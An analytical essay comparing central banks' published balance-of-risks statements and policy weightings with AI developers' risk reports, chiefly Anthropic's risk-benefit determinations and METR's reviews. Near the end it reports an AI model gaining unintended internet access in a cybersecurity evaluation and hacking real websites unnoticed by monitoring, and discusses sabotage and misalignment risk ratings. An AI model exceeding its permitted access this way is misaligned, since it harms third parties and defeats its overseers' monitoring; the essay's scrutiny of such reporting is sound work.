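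The 2000 reform was supposed to stop the Committee from announcing a lean, but in 2026 three members voted against the statement because of the lean in it, even though they agreed with leaving the rate unchanged. One of them, Hammack (2026), explained in *Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth Hammack* that the Committee had added the phrase to signal a pause in its cuts rather than an end to them. She no longer considered that signal appropriate because inflation pressure was widespread and oil prices were rising. A fourth member, Stephen Miran, dissented because he wanted a cut. Reuters' *Fed holds rates steady, cites elevated inflation; three dissents against 'easing bias'* (2026) described the decision as the Fed's most divided since 1992.

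In June, at its first meeting under a new chairman, Kevin Warsh, the Committee shortened its statement to about 130 words (The National, *Kevin Warsh seeks overhaul of Federal Reserve operations*, 2026) and removed the hint of further rate cuts (Rugaber, *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*, Associated Press, 2026). The vote was unanimous. The official text published by the Federal Reserve contains no sentence about the balance of risks.

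The three statements since then have not restored one. The full texts for July and October, published by the Federal Reserve and in Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), show this. In September, the Federal Reserve announced a unanimous vote to raise rates. Bao's (2026) phrase-by-phrase comparison of that statement with July's, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, shows no new sentence about risks.

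| Meeting in 2026 | Target rate | Vote | Which risk is greater? | Stated lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 8–4 | No judgement, only "attentive to the risks to both sides" | Towards cuts |
| June | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 12–0 | Not mentioned | None |
| July | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 9–3 | Not mentioned | None |
| September | Raised to 3.75–4% | 12–0 | Not mentioned | None |
| October | Held at 3.75–4% | 10–2 | Not mentioned | None |

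Warsh defended the change at a press conference (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). He said the Committee had agreed that forward guidance, a central bank's public indication of its likely future policy, did not suit the moment. Some members objected to it only for the time being, and others objected on principle. Warsh himself argued that central bankers learn about the economy from market prices, but that if traders spend their time guessing what the Fed will do, those prices only reflect what the Fed has already said. He wanted traders to study the economy instead.

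That is a good argument against publishing a lean, because traders can copy it, but a weaker argument against publishing a weighting. A trader who knew exactly how the Committee weighed inflation against unemployment would still have to forecast both herself.

The Fed still publishes its assessment of the balance of risks, but readers now have to look for it in minutes, projections and press conferences. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for June record that officials judged the risks to inflation to be still tilted upwards and the risks to employment to have eased a little. Almost all of them also submitted their own views of the balance of risks with their economic projections. In September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh summarised officials' projections as showing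 inflation risks "to the upside" and labour risks "roughly balanced". The whole Committee had voted on the old risk sentence, whereas these sources summarise individuals' views. Warsh has also appointed a task force that may change the projections.

The projections also still partly reveal which way officials lean. In June, nine officials projected a rate rise by the end of the year, and a reporter pointed out that markets were treating this as forward guidance. Warsh replied that his colleagues had submitted their forecasts in pencil, with big erasers. The Committee raised the rate three months later.

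Since June, every statement has included the sentence "The Committee will deliver price stability", with no matching promise about jobs. Inflation had been above target for more than five years, while unemployment had barely moved in a year, so even a committee that cared equally about both would have concentrated on inflation. The missing promise therefore does not by itself show that the Committee puts inflation first. The July minutes, which the Federal Reserve published later, describe the sentence as a sign of resolve on both goals.

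The Federal Reserve will also issue fewer statements. Warsh announced in October that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will have no vote on rates and no policy statement (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). He expects two such meetings in 2028.

### Carney's lambda

Other central banks also publish assessed balances. The European Central Bank regularly describes the risks to growth as balanced or tilted to one side, and the Bank of England has long published its inflation forecasts as fan charts of possible outcomes, which can be wider above the central path than below it. Central banks publish weightings much less often. The fullest public discussion of one by a serving central banker is probably a speech Mark Carney gave as governor of the Bank of England.

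Carney (2017), in *Lambda*, starts with a loss function, a formula that gives each outcome a cost so that decisions can be compared:

Loss = (π − π\*)² + λ(y − y\*)²

Here π is inflation and π\* is its target, while y is output and y\* is its trend, roughly what the economy can produce without overheating. The difference between y and y\* is the output gap. Because both terms are squared, a miss of two points is four times as bad as a miss of one, and misses in either direction are equally bad. Lambda (λ) is the weight on the output gap. If it is a quarter, an output gap of two points is as bad as an inflation miss of one point. If it is zero, the policymaker cares only about inflation, and economists call them an "inflation nutter".

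Lambda matters only when the bank's two goals conflict. Suppose that dearer imports add *u* points to inflation, and that each point of output gap changes inflation by κ (kappa) points. If the output gap is *x*, inflation misses its target by *u* + κ*x*, and the loss is

(*u* + κ*x*)² + λ*x*².

The loss is smallest where its slope with respect to *x* is zero, which means κ(*u* + κ*x*) + λ*x* = 0. Since *u* + κ*x* is the inflation miss, this can be rearranged into Carney's condition for the best trade-off:

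π − π\* = −(λ/κ)(y − y\*).

The bank should therefore accept some excess inflation and some lost output, in a ratio that depends on lambda and kappa. With kappa at a half, Carney's own assumption, an import shock that would add two points to inflation leads to these choices:

| Lambda | Inflation above target (points) | Output below trend (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
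| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

So two banks could face the same shock, agree completely about how the economy works, and choose recessions of very different depth.

Carney then works backwards from the record of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates. Across the years since Britain adopted an inflation target, inflation was about 0.3 points further above target for each point that output was further below trend. After the financial crisis of 2008, the figure was about 0.55. Multiplying both by a kappa of a half gives a lambda of 0.1 to 0.2 for the whole period and about a quarter for the years after the crisis. (At one point, the speech describes output gaps as half the size of inflation misses. Carney's formula and his fitted line both imply the reverse.)

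These estimates are uncertain. If the true kappa were a quarter, the same record would imply a lambda half as large. Carney acknowledges that the fitted relationship leaves about two thirds of the variation in inflation unexplained. The American estimates he cites centre on about a half, but two of them, from similar periods, differ by a factor of thirty, even though economists have decades of interest-rate decisions to study. The lower, 0.1, would describe a central bank that cared about little except inflation, and the higher, 3, one that cared mostly about output.

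Carney gives five reasons why the estimated lambda moves:

- The estimate mixes the Committee's values with its members' beliefs about the economy. Members who disagree about kappa will seem to have different lambdas even if they share the same values.
- Shocks differ. A jump in petrol prices raises inflation only briefly, so the Committee can ignore it and seem relaxed about inflation. A fall in the pound raises inflation for longer, so the Committee may have to act and will seem stricter.
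- The effect of interest rates on the economy changes over time, and newer tools such as large-scale bond purchases are less well understood. A bank that is unsure what its tools will do may prefer to move gradually, which leaves relatively less weight for stabilising output.
- If people begin to doubt that inflation will return to target, the Committee may have to bring it down faster than usual, which means a lower lambda.
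- Some uncertainties are too deep for anyone to attach probabilities to them. The Committee may then try to avoid the worst outcomes instead of aiming for the best average.

Only some of these are changes in what the Committee wants. Different beliefs about kappa and different kinds of shock can change the estimate without changing the weighting. According to Carney's account of the minutes, the vast majority of the Committee's disagreements have been about the state and workings of the economy rather than about goals. He chaired the Committee, so he had an interest in that conclusion, and he does not give a count.

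### Has any bank published its weighting?

Janet Yellen, who later chaired the Fed, came close in a 2012 speech that described a "balanced approach" to its two goals. Carney interprets this as equal weights on misses in inflation and unemployment. That may be equivalent to his own weight of a quarter on output, though it looks much larger. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment moves by about half as much as the output gap. An unemployment miss of one point then goes with an output gap of two points, and since both are squared, a weight of 1 on unemployment equals a weight of a quarter on output. If unemployment moved by only a third as much, the equivalent weight would be one ninth. A published ratio is therefore of little use unless the publisher also specifies the units.

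Norges Bank, the central bank of Norway, has been more systematic. From 2005, it published a forecast of its own interest rate together with criteria for judging the planned path. The path should bring inflation back towards the target and strike a reasonable balance between inflation and the use of the economy's capacity. Outsiders can use these criteria to ask the bank sensible questions, but they don't define "reasonable" numerically. In 2012, the bank also published a loss function with numerical weights for use in its economic model. This shows that a central bank can publish an explicit weighting, though the formula only informed the board's decisions.

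The Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who later became a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, has argued since the early 2000s that central banks should announce an explicit loss function, including a figure for lambda. Otherwise, a bank that aims for "flexible" control of inflation can justify almost any path after the event. If the bank announces its loss function, outsiders can use its own forecasts to check whether a different interest rate would have produced a smaller loss. Critics usually object that a committee could never agree on a figure. Svensson replies that its members already vote on interest rates and could vote on lambda too, with the median becoming the official value.

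Frederic Mishkin, an American economist who later joined the Fed's board, argued in 2004 that publishing the formula would take transparency too far, because it would complicate a central bank's message and distract the public from its long-run aims. Carney's speech suggests that the formula can also leave out something important. He observes that the standard loss function before 2008 had no term for financial stability. A central bank could have published its lambda, followed it faithfully and still missed the build-up of debt that led to the crisis. Carney sketches a longer formula that adds financial stability whenever a separate committee at the Bank sees a danger to it.

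That difficulty is a reason to revise a published loss function, but not necessarily to keep it private. Economists can point out a missing term more easily when the formula is public. But most central banks have not taken Svensson's advice, and the Fed has recently moved in the opposite direction.

### Who chooses the goals?

Central banks can leave their weighting unstated partly because others choose their goals. As Carney puts it, "Society chooses the ends". The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2 percent, and the Bank of England decides how to reach it. In the United States, Congress requires the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, although the Fed itself defined stable prices as 2 percent inflation.

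Governments adopted this arrangement for economic as well as democratic reasons. They had been tempted to promise low inflation and then let it rise to boost the economy, especially before elections. Firms and households learned to expect this and raised prices and wages in advance, so inflation rose without any lasting gain in jobs. A government removes this temptation by fixing the inflation target and letting an independent bank set the interest rate.

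Elected bodies also decide part of the weighting. Carney says the Bank of England's instructions make price stability the primary goal, ahead of growth and employment, whereas Congress did not rank the Fed's goals. But a ranking does not determine how fast a bank should bring inflation down when doing so would put people out of work, and Carney concedes that no government could write such decisions into a contract in advance. Since 2013, the British government has instead required the Bank to explain them. In exceptional circumstances, the Bank must also say how long it intends to take to return inflation to target. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank must also explain itself in an open letter.

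The Bank faced such a choice in August 2016, after Britain had voted to leave the European Union. The pound had fallen sharply, which would raise import prices, and the Bank expected weaker growth. It could have raised rates to restrain inflation, but it cut them by a quarter of a percentage point and announced £70 billion of asset purchases, accepting higher inflation for a time to protect output and jobs. Members of Parliament could question that choice against a target and instructions that an elected government had written.

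Central banks therefore offer only a limited precedent for AI. They have mostly published an assessed balance, sometimes a lean and very rarely a weighting, and they have done so within goals that a legislature or government set for them. An AI developer that published an assessed balance today would be in a position more like the Bank of England's before 1998. The Bank's former governor Eddie George remarked that for half a century the law did not attempt to define its objectives, and Carney adds that nobody could then judge whether it was acting in line with society's view of the public good.

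## Did the statements make central banks easier to predict?

The Federal Reserve's statements let investors predict its decisions earlier, but by the day of a decision their predictions were about as accurate as before the Fed published any statements about risk. Economists can measure this using federal funds futures, contracts that investors trade every day to bet on US interest rates. Each contract pays out according to the average rate in a given month, so its price shows roughly what rate investors expect. If the price jumps when the Fed announces a decision, the decision surprised them. Economists measure the surprise in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so the Fed's usual quarter-point step is 25 basis points.

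### Direction and timing

The oldest evidence concerns the lean in the Fed's instructions to its trading desk from 1983 to 1999. Thornton and Wheelock compared it with 122 changes in the Fed's target rate. The Fed made 80 of those changes while a lean was in force, and 72 of the 80 were in the direction of the lean. Someone who knew the lean, and also knew that a change was coming, could have predicted its direction with 90 percent accuracy.

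But the lean was little help in predicting whether a change was coming. A lean was in force on 58 percent of business days, so about 58 percent of changes should have happened under one if the two were unrelated. Leaving out the eight changes that went against the lean, the actual share was 63.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From 1994, when the Fed began to make nearly all its changes at scheduled meetings, it changed the rate at 8 of the 23 meetings that followed a lean and at 7 of the 24 others.

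Both findings can be true because a lean can shift probability from one kind of move to the other. Suppose that without a lean, the Committee has a 15 percent chance of raising the rate at its next meeting and a 15 percent chance of cutting it. A lean towards higher rates might change those figures to 27 and 3 percent. The chance of a change is still 30 percent, but nine in ten changes are now in the direction of the lean. This fits a result by the economists Lapp and Pearce, which Thornton and Wheelock mention, that a lean made a move in its direction more likely. There were also so few meetings that a modest effect on the total chance of a change could have gone undetected.

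The Committee had reasons to lean without expecting to move. At 70 of the 135 meetings it left the rate alone but adopted a lean, and at 15 it changed the rate and adopted none. Thornton and Wheelock found this pattern too common to be chance, which suggests that the lean was often a concession to members who had wanted to act at once. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Committee from 1987 to 2006, gave another reason in 1995, when he told colleagues that the lean was "really more appropriately a loss function issue" (transcript quoted in Cieslak, Hansen and Pang, 2026, *Risk Management in Monetary Policy*). He meant that it reflected the consequences of being wrong more than a best guess about policy. A committee could lean towards higher rates because it would especially regret acting too late, even if it thought a rise unlikely.

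### Investors used the risk sentence as a forecast

In 2000 the Fed replaced its statement of which way it was leaning on interest rates with a sentence about risks, and told people not to take it as a sign of the next move. Rasche and Thornton (2002), in *The FOMC's Balance-of-Risks Statement and Market Expectations of Policy Actions*, looked at futures prices and newspaper reports after each meeting and found that people still took the sentence as a sign. In May 2000, for example, the Los Angeles Times treated the Fed's warning about inflation as a hint of another rate rise the following month.

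The Fed sometimes encouraged this reading. On 19 December 2000, it switched from warning about inflation to warning about economic weakness but left the rate unchanged. Two weeks later, before its next scheduled meeting, it cut the rate by half a point. According to the December minutes, members knew the new sentence "could strengthen expectations regarding future monetary policy easing". One member later told the Financial Times that policy had become as much about signalling future rate changes as about making them.

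All 14 Fed rate changes in 2000 and 2001 came after a statement that named the matching risk, but not every such statement was followed by a change. *The Balance of Risks*, a 2002 St. Louis Fed note by Rasche and Thornton, covers the period up to March 2002. The Fed cut the rate by the next scheduled meeting after 11 of 13 warnings about weakness, but raised it after only 2 of 7 warnings about inflation. Rasche and Thornton suggest that a weakening economy soon shows up in jobs and sales, whereas a real rise in inflation takes months to confirm. They also cite the view of Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chairman, that central bankers face more political criticism for raising rates early than for cutting them early.

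Even the 11 out of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 11 cuts came in a single run in 2001. Someone who ignored the statements and guessed that the Fed would repeat its last move would also have done well that year.

Investors did not rely on the sentence alone either. At the last five meetings of 2000 they correctly expected no change, even though the Fed had warned about inflation in the statement before each one. In January 2002, while the Fed's warning about economic weakness was still in force, a gloomy speech by Greenspan led them to expect another cut. An unnamed Fed official then told two newspapers that people had made too much of the speech, Greenspan gave more cheerful testimony to the Senate, and investors almost entirely stopped expecting a cut. The Fed left the rate unchanged.

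### Earlier, but no more accurate

*Transparency, Disclosure, and the Federal Reserve* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2007) provides the most direct test. It compares the five years before May 1999, when the Fed disclosed its lean only after the following meeting, with the five years after, when it immediately announced its lean and, later, its assessment of the balance of risks.

| | February 1994 to April 1999 | May 1999 to April 2004 |
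|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 44 | 42 |
| Rate changes after a statement that pointed one way | 6 of 21 | 17 of 29 |
| Rate changes after a balanced statement | 8 of 23 | 2 of 13 |
| Average surprise on the day of the decision | 5 basis points | 5 basis points |
| Average shift in three-month rates between meetings, when a rate change followed | 36 basis points | 21 basis points |

The second and third rows show that the wording became much more informative. In the earlier period, a change was no more likely after a lean than after a neutral instruction. In the later period, a statement that pointed one way came before a change 59 percent of the time, and a balanced one 15 percent of the time. (The count is slightly generous, because Ehrmann and Fratzscher credit one statement in 2002 with a cut that came two meetings later.)

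Yet the average surprise on decision days did not fall, because before 1999 investors had collected the same information from other sources, mainly speeches and testimony by Fed officials. Before the quarter-point rise of March 1997, the Committee had adopted a lean toward raising rates but kept it private, and market rates began to climb only when Greenspan testified to the Senate three weeks later. Before the quarter-point rise of February 2000, the Fed had announced its concern about inflation at the previous meeting, and three-month rates reflected most of the coming increase within a day. In the earlier period, comments on policy at congressional hearings moved some interest rates by as much as 8 basis points, but most of that effect disappeared after 1999.

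So the statements gave the public, all at once, what professional Fed-watchers had pieced together over several weeks. That has some value even if the final forecast is no better, since a small bank or a pension fund can read one sentence more easily than it can follow every speech. Ehrmann and Fratzscher also found that after 1999 the Fed's decisions no longer made short-term interest rates more volatile.

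The comparison has two weaknesses. The later period includes the 2001 recession, when the Fed moved often and in one direction, which makes any statement look more predictive. Surprises were also already small, so there was little room for improvement. Several earlier studies that Ehrmann and Fratzscher review found a clearer gain in accuracy from a simpler reform in February 1994, when the Fed started announcing its rate decisions on the day it made them. The Cleveland Fed's *FOMC Communications and the Predictability of Near-Term Policy Decisions* (2006) reports that investors got better at predicting decisions over the following decade, especially two to three months ahead. This fits the idea that they learned earlier, though the improvement reflects all the reforms together.

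### The effect on longer-term rates

Statements can also change what investors expect well beyond the next meeting. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, measured how prices moved in the half hour around each of 138 Fed announcements between 1990 and 2004. They split the movement into the surprise about the current rate and any shift in expected rates over the coming year that this surprise did not explain. The second part was usually much larger when the Fed issued a statement.

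The surprise about the current rate explained only 8 percent of the movement in the yield on ten-year government bonds. Adding the second part raised the figure to 74 percent. By this measure, statements accounted for 75 to 90 percent of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year yields. In January 2004, the Fed left its rate alone, as everyone expected, but it dropped a promise to keep rates low for "a considerable period", and five-year yields jumped by 25 basis points in half an hour.

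The second part is a residual, so it can also reflect other news. In January 2001, it was large because an unexpected cut convinced investors that fewer cuts would be needed later. Still, nine of its ten largest values fell on days with a statement, and four of those came from a change in the lean or the assessed balance. This is good evidence that investors took the wording seriously, but it cannot show that they interpreted it correctly, because a misunderstanding moves prices as much as real information does.

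### The warnings of 1999 and 2003

Two of those four statements date from 1999, when the Fed first announced its lean and complained that markets overreacted. Some officials had expected trouble. Transcripts studied by Cieslak and colleagues show that Governor Edward Kelley warned at a July 1998 meeting that an announced lean might move markets as much as half a rate change, or not at all, and that the Committee could never know in advance. Gürkaynak and colleagues estimate that the first announcement, in May 1999, raised the rate investors expected a year ahead by about 18 basis points.

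In hindsight, that reaction was not too strong. The Fed raised its rate in June, and a year after the announcement the rate was 1.75 percentage points higher. The Committee worried that investors were treating each lean as a promise about the next meeting, but its own members could not say what else a lean meant. In August William Poole, the president of the St. Louis Fed, told his colleagues that the market was unclear about the meaning of the lean and that "we ourselves around this table are unclear."

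The Fed's warning in May 2003 that inflation might fall too far did more damage. Investors took it to mean that the Fed would make large rate cuts and perhaps buy government bonds. The ten-year yield fell to about 3.1 percent by mid-June, its lowest in more than four decades. On 25 June the Fed cut its rate by a quarter of a point, when many had expected half a point. Better economic news and more optimistic testimony from Greenspan followed, and by the end of July the yield was about 4.5 percent. Anyone who had bought bonds in June because of the warning had lost a lot of money, and mortgage rates rose sharply. Mortgage investors pushed yields up further by selling government bonds to protect themselves.

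The Fed correctly predicted the direction of its next move, so the May statement would count as a success in a simple tally. But investors mistook the Committee's description of a small chance of a very bad outcome for a forecast. At the August meeting, Ben Bernanke, then a governor, said that the Committee's words had recently been "far more powerful than our policy decision".

### Can people rely too heavily on a public signal?

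In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published a theory of how a public signal could make people's judgements worse. In their model, everyone wants to estimate some fact about the economy, but everyone also wants to be close to what others estimate, as a trader does who must soon sell to other traders. Each person has a private signal with precision β and sees the same public signal with precision α. (A more precise signal has a smaller average squared error.) If *r* is the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1, people give the public signal a weight of

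α / (α + (1 − *r*)β).

Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a smaller weight, α / (α + β). The signal gets extra weight because it also helps people guess what everyone else will think.

Suppose *r* is three quarters and the public signal is a tenth as precise as each private one. The most accurate estimate would give the public signal a weight of 9 percent, but people give it 29 percent, and its errors, unlike private ones, push everyone's estimates in the same direction. The average squared error is then 33 percent higher than with no public signal. If the public signal is half as precise as a private one, publishing it makes no difference to the average squared error. If the two are equally precise, publishing reduces that error by 32 percent.

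Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model, read properly, supports openness. Making a public signal more precise does harm only if α is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)β, which is never more than β/8. For harm to occur, the public signal must therefore be less than one eighth as precise as each person's private information. If it is at least as precise as that information, publishing it is always better than publishing nothing. Svensson thought the harmful case unlikely because central banks employ large forecasting staffs and their forecasts usually compare well with private ones.

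His arithmetic is right, but both sides assume that people know what the signal means, and in 1999 and 2003 people did not. A central bank with an excellent forecast can still send a poor signal if it reduces the forecast to one of three phrases that readers interpret differently. The lesson is to make the signal clearer, and the theory gives little support for withholding it.

### Measuring the lean from transcripts

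A newer paper, Cieslak, Hansen and Pang's *Risk Management in Monetary Policy* (2025 draft), measures the lean from transcripts of Committee meetings held between August 1987 and December 2019. It takes the sentences about policy from the part of each meeting in which members discussed what to do, and counts the phrases that favour higher rates and those that favour lower rates. Each meeting's score is the difference between the two counts, divided by the length of the discussion.

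Cieslak and colleagues then compared the score with the Fed's departures from a standard interest-rate rule. The rule predicts each rate change from the forecasts that Fed staff prepared before the meeting, and the departure is the part of the change that the forecasts don't explain. Between 1987 and 2007, the score accounted for 28 percent of the variation in these departures. It also predicted decisions up to eight meetings, or about a year, ahead. When members' language favoured higher rates by one standard deviation more than usual, the rate a year later was about 40 basis points higher than staff forecasts and recent rates would predict.

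This seems to conflict with Thornton and Wheelock, who found that a lean did little to predict whether a change was coming. But the lean had only three settings, and they mostly tested its predictions only up to the next meeting. The score can register mild or strong feeling, and most of its predictive power builds up over the first four meetings.

Outsiders could not have used the score at the time, because the Fed releases its transcripts only after five years. The 28 percent figure also comes from comparing what members said at a meeting with what they decided at that same meeting, so it is not a forecast. The study shows that the Committee had information about its future decisions that it could have published, but not how much of that information reached the public.

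A lean can also be useful when no rate change follows. Between July 1996 and September 1998 the Committee leaned towards higher rates at most meetings but raised the rate only once. Over that period the term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, fell by about 90 basis points. In the 2026 version of their review, Cieslak and colleagues argue that the leans reassured investors that the Fed would act if inflation rose. This may partly explain the fall, though investors were also buying American bonds because of the Asian financial crisis.

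Their other example is close to a published change in weighting. In August 2020 the Fed announced that it would let inflation run above 2 percent for a time and would respond to employment only when it was too low. Investors then expected short-term rates to stay near zero through most of 2021. But the term premium rose from late 2020, and by mid-2022 it had made its largest cumulative increase since 1994. Cieslak and colleagues attribute this to doubt about how the Fed would now respond to high inflation. The surge in inflation would probably have raised the premium anyway. Still, the Fed had told people more about its priorities but left them less sure how it would act, because it had not explained what it would do if inflation rose too far. It reversed the 2020 change in 2025.

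### Predictability after June 2026

The Fed has made four rate decisions since it stopped publishing a lean or an assessed balance in its statement. If Ehrmann and Fratzscher's result still holds, surprises on decision days should stay about the same, while investors form their expectations later and pay more attention to speeches.

Four decisions are too few to test the first part. In Ehrmann and Fratzscher's data, the size of individual surprises had a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 11 basis points, so the average over four decisions is uncertain by 4 to 6 basis points. The average surprise could double from 5 to 10 basis points and still be hard to distinguish from chance. The reaction to speeches can be tested sooner, because Fed officials comment on policy far more often than they vote on it. If speeches and hearings now move interest rates more than they did before June, investors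 are using other sources in place of the missing sentence, as they did in the 1990s.

### What carries over to AI

An AI company that publishes an assessed balance should expect people to treat it as a forecast of its next release, even if it tells them not to. The Fed explicitly gave a similar warning, and newspapers ignored it within weeks. If the company describes a small chance of catastrophic misuse, readers could also mistake the severity of the outcome for its likelihood, as readers of the Fed's statement did in May 2003. Stating the probability and the harm separately would help prevent this.

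Checking whether such statements work would be much harder for AI developers than it was for the Fed. Ehrmann and Fratzscher needed 86 meetings, and a developer that made four major releases a year would take more than 20 years to reach that number. Issuing a statement with every decision to widen or restrict access would be faster, but those decisions vary far more than quarter-point rate changes do.

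AI decisions also have no good equivalent of the futures market. Prediction markets take bets on when some models will appear, but a release date depends on engineering and competition as well as caution. Without a record of what people expected beforehand, nobody can measure how much a decision surprised them. Researchers could ask a panel of forecasters what they expect before each decision, as Reuters polled market participants before each Fed meeting.

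It takes longer to learn whether a statement judged the risks correctly than whether it predicted the decision. Outsiders learn within weeks whether the Fed moved as its statement suggested, and within a year or two whether inflation rose. They would also learn fairly soon whether a developer released a model, but the harm from a release might take years to appear. If the developer withholds the model, nobody ever observes what a release would have done. A developer could therefore become easy to predict while its assessment of the balance of risks remained wrong.

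Svensson's condition probably favours publication when a developer describes its own model, because the developer has run tests that outsiders cannot. The case for publication is less clear when several developers are studying the same danger. If they want to act alike, they could give a confident statement from the most prominent company more weight than their own test results, and an error in it would spread to all of them.

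## What do AI companies publish about the trade-off?

Frontier developers publish long documents about the risks of their models, but say much less about what people lose when a developer is too careful. Their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards needed for different AI capabilities, consist mostly of thresholds and promised precautions. Anthropic comes closest to a balance-of-risks statement, because its framework requires it to say every few months whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. It gives this assessment without saying how much weight it puts on each side.

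### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses several catastrophic dangers, including help with biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. It must also contain a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not specify how to measure benefits, how to compare them with risks, or by how much they should exceed the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

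The first determination appeared in February in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where it takes up two sentences in more than 100 pages. Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in each of four categories. It concluded that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company able to do several potentially beneficial things. On page 91, the report calls the effects of speeding up AI a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". The executive summary repeats the conclusion without the caveat.

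The caveat could matter more than the ratings, because rivals can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. Progress at Anthropic can therefore speed up companies with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also mentions a possible advantage of speed: if very advanced AI arrives sooner, there will be less hardware for it to run on, which might slow down whatever follows. Anthropic does not estimate the size of either effect.

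The determination is an assessed balance, since it implies that stopping would now be a worse mistake than continuing. But it covers the whole company, and it counts the benefits of Anthropic "operating as a frontier AI company". Anthropic says it can put extra effort into valuable uses such as medicine and education, make safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples include scientific tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days and discounts of 70 to 75 percent for non-profits. A hospital that wants to know whether Anthropic was too cautious about one particular model would learn little from this, because the determination compares continuing with leaving frontier AI development altogether.

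Anthropic has an interest in concluding that society benefits from its success. It says it does not want to preserve its position "at all costs", but does not specify what would lead it to give that position up. It also expects the section on benefits to become more important if the risks rise.

Even when the risks are low, the verdict depends on how the company weighs the harm of a catastrophe against the loss of the benefits. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing the benefits, the cut-off is a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a risk that most people would call low could still be too high. When a company says that it passes its own test, readers therefore learn only that it believes the risk is below its cut-off, not how close the risk is to it.

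### Why did the risk rating rise in August?

Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misalignment since February. A misaligned AI system acts in ways that its developers would reject if they fully understood them. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of sabotage by such a system as "very low but not negligible". Its later report on Claude Mythos Preview called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

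Anthropic later explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in one evaluation the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents it hacked real websites. He adds that Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. The incidents were therefore evidence about Anthropic's monitoring as well as its models.

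The August report argues, step by step, that the risk is very low, but gives it the higher rating of "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz points out that one of the steps already rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could hardly be lower. He thinks "low" is the right rating anyway, because the argument itself could be wrong.

The adjustment mixes evidence about the probability of harm with caution about underestimating it, which a balance-of-risks statement should keep separate. If the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its argument, the probability of harm did rise. If Anthropic still believed in the lower probability but chose the higher rating because an underestimate would be worse than an overestimate, the rating partly reflects how it weighs those two errors. Greenspan described the Fed's lean in much the same way. A reader who sees only the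 word "low" cannot tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from caution.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic again concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. The company supported this conclusion with a longer list of good works than before, including the restricted release of Mythos Preview, support for some safety laws, and the publication of embarrassing information about itself. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of these claims but notes that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the conclusion.

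The section on biological weapons comes closer to a calculation, for weapons that could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. According to Mowshowitz, the report gives a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group tries to build such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that it succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Multiplying the three gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The report's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs far too low.

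The report also says that a 1 percent annual chance of another event like Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2 percent a year. If the damage were ten times as large, the expected harm would be at least twice that benchmark. Anthropic's models would be responsible only for the share they add. Still, these figures give readers a rough probability and size for one kind of harm, which they could compare with the benefits if Anthropic put figures on those too.

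### How much can outsiders check?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff use heavily, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

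The terms of the reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

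These reviews make it harder for Anthropic to understate a risk without anyone noticing. But the policy calls for reviewers' advice only on how to reduce risks further. Reviewers can dispute any key claim, including one about benefits, but nobody is assigned to check whether Anthropic withheld something it should have released.

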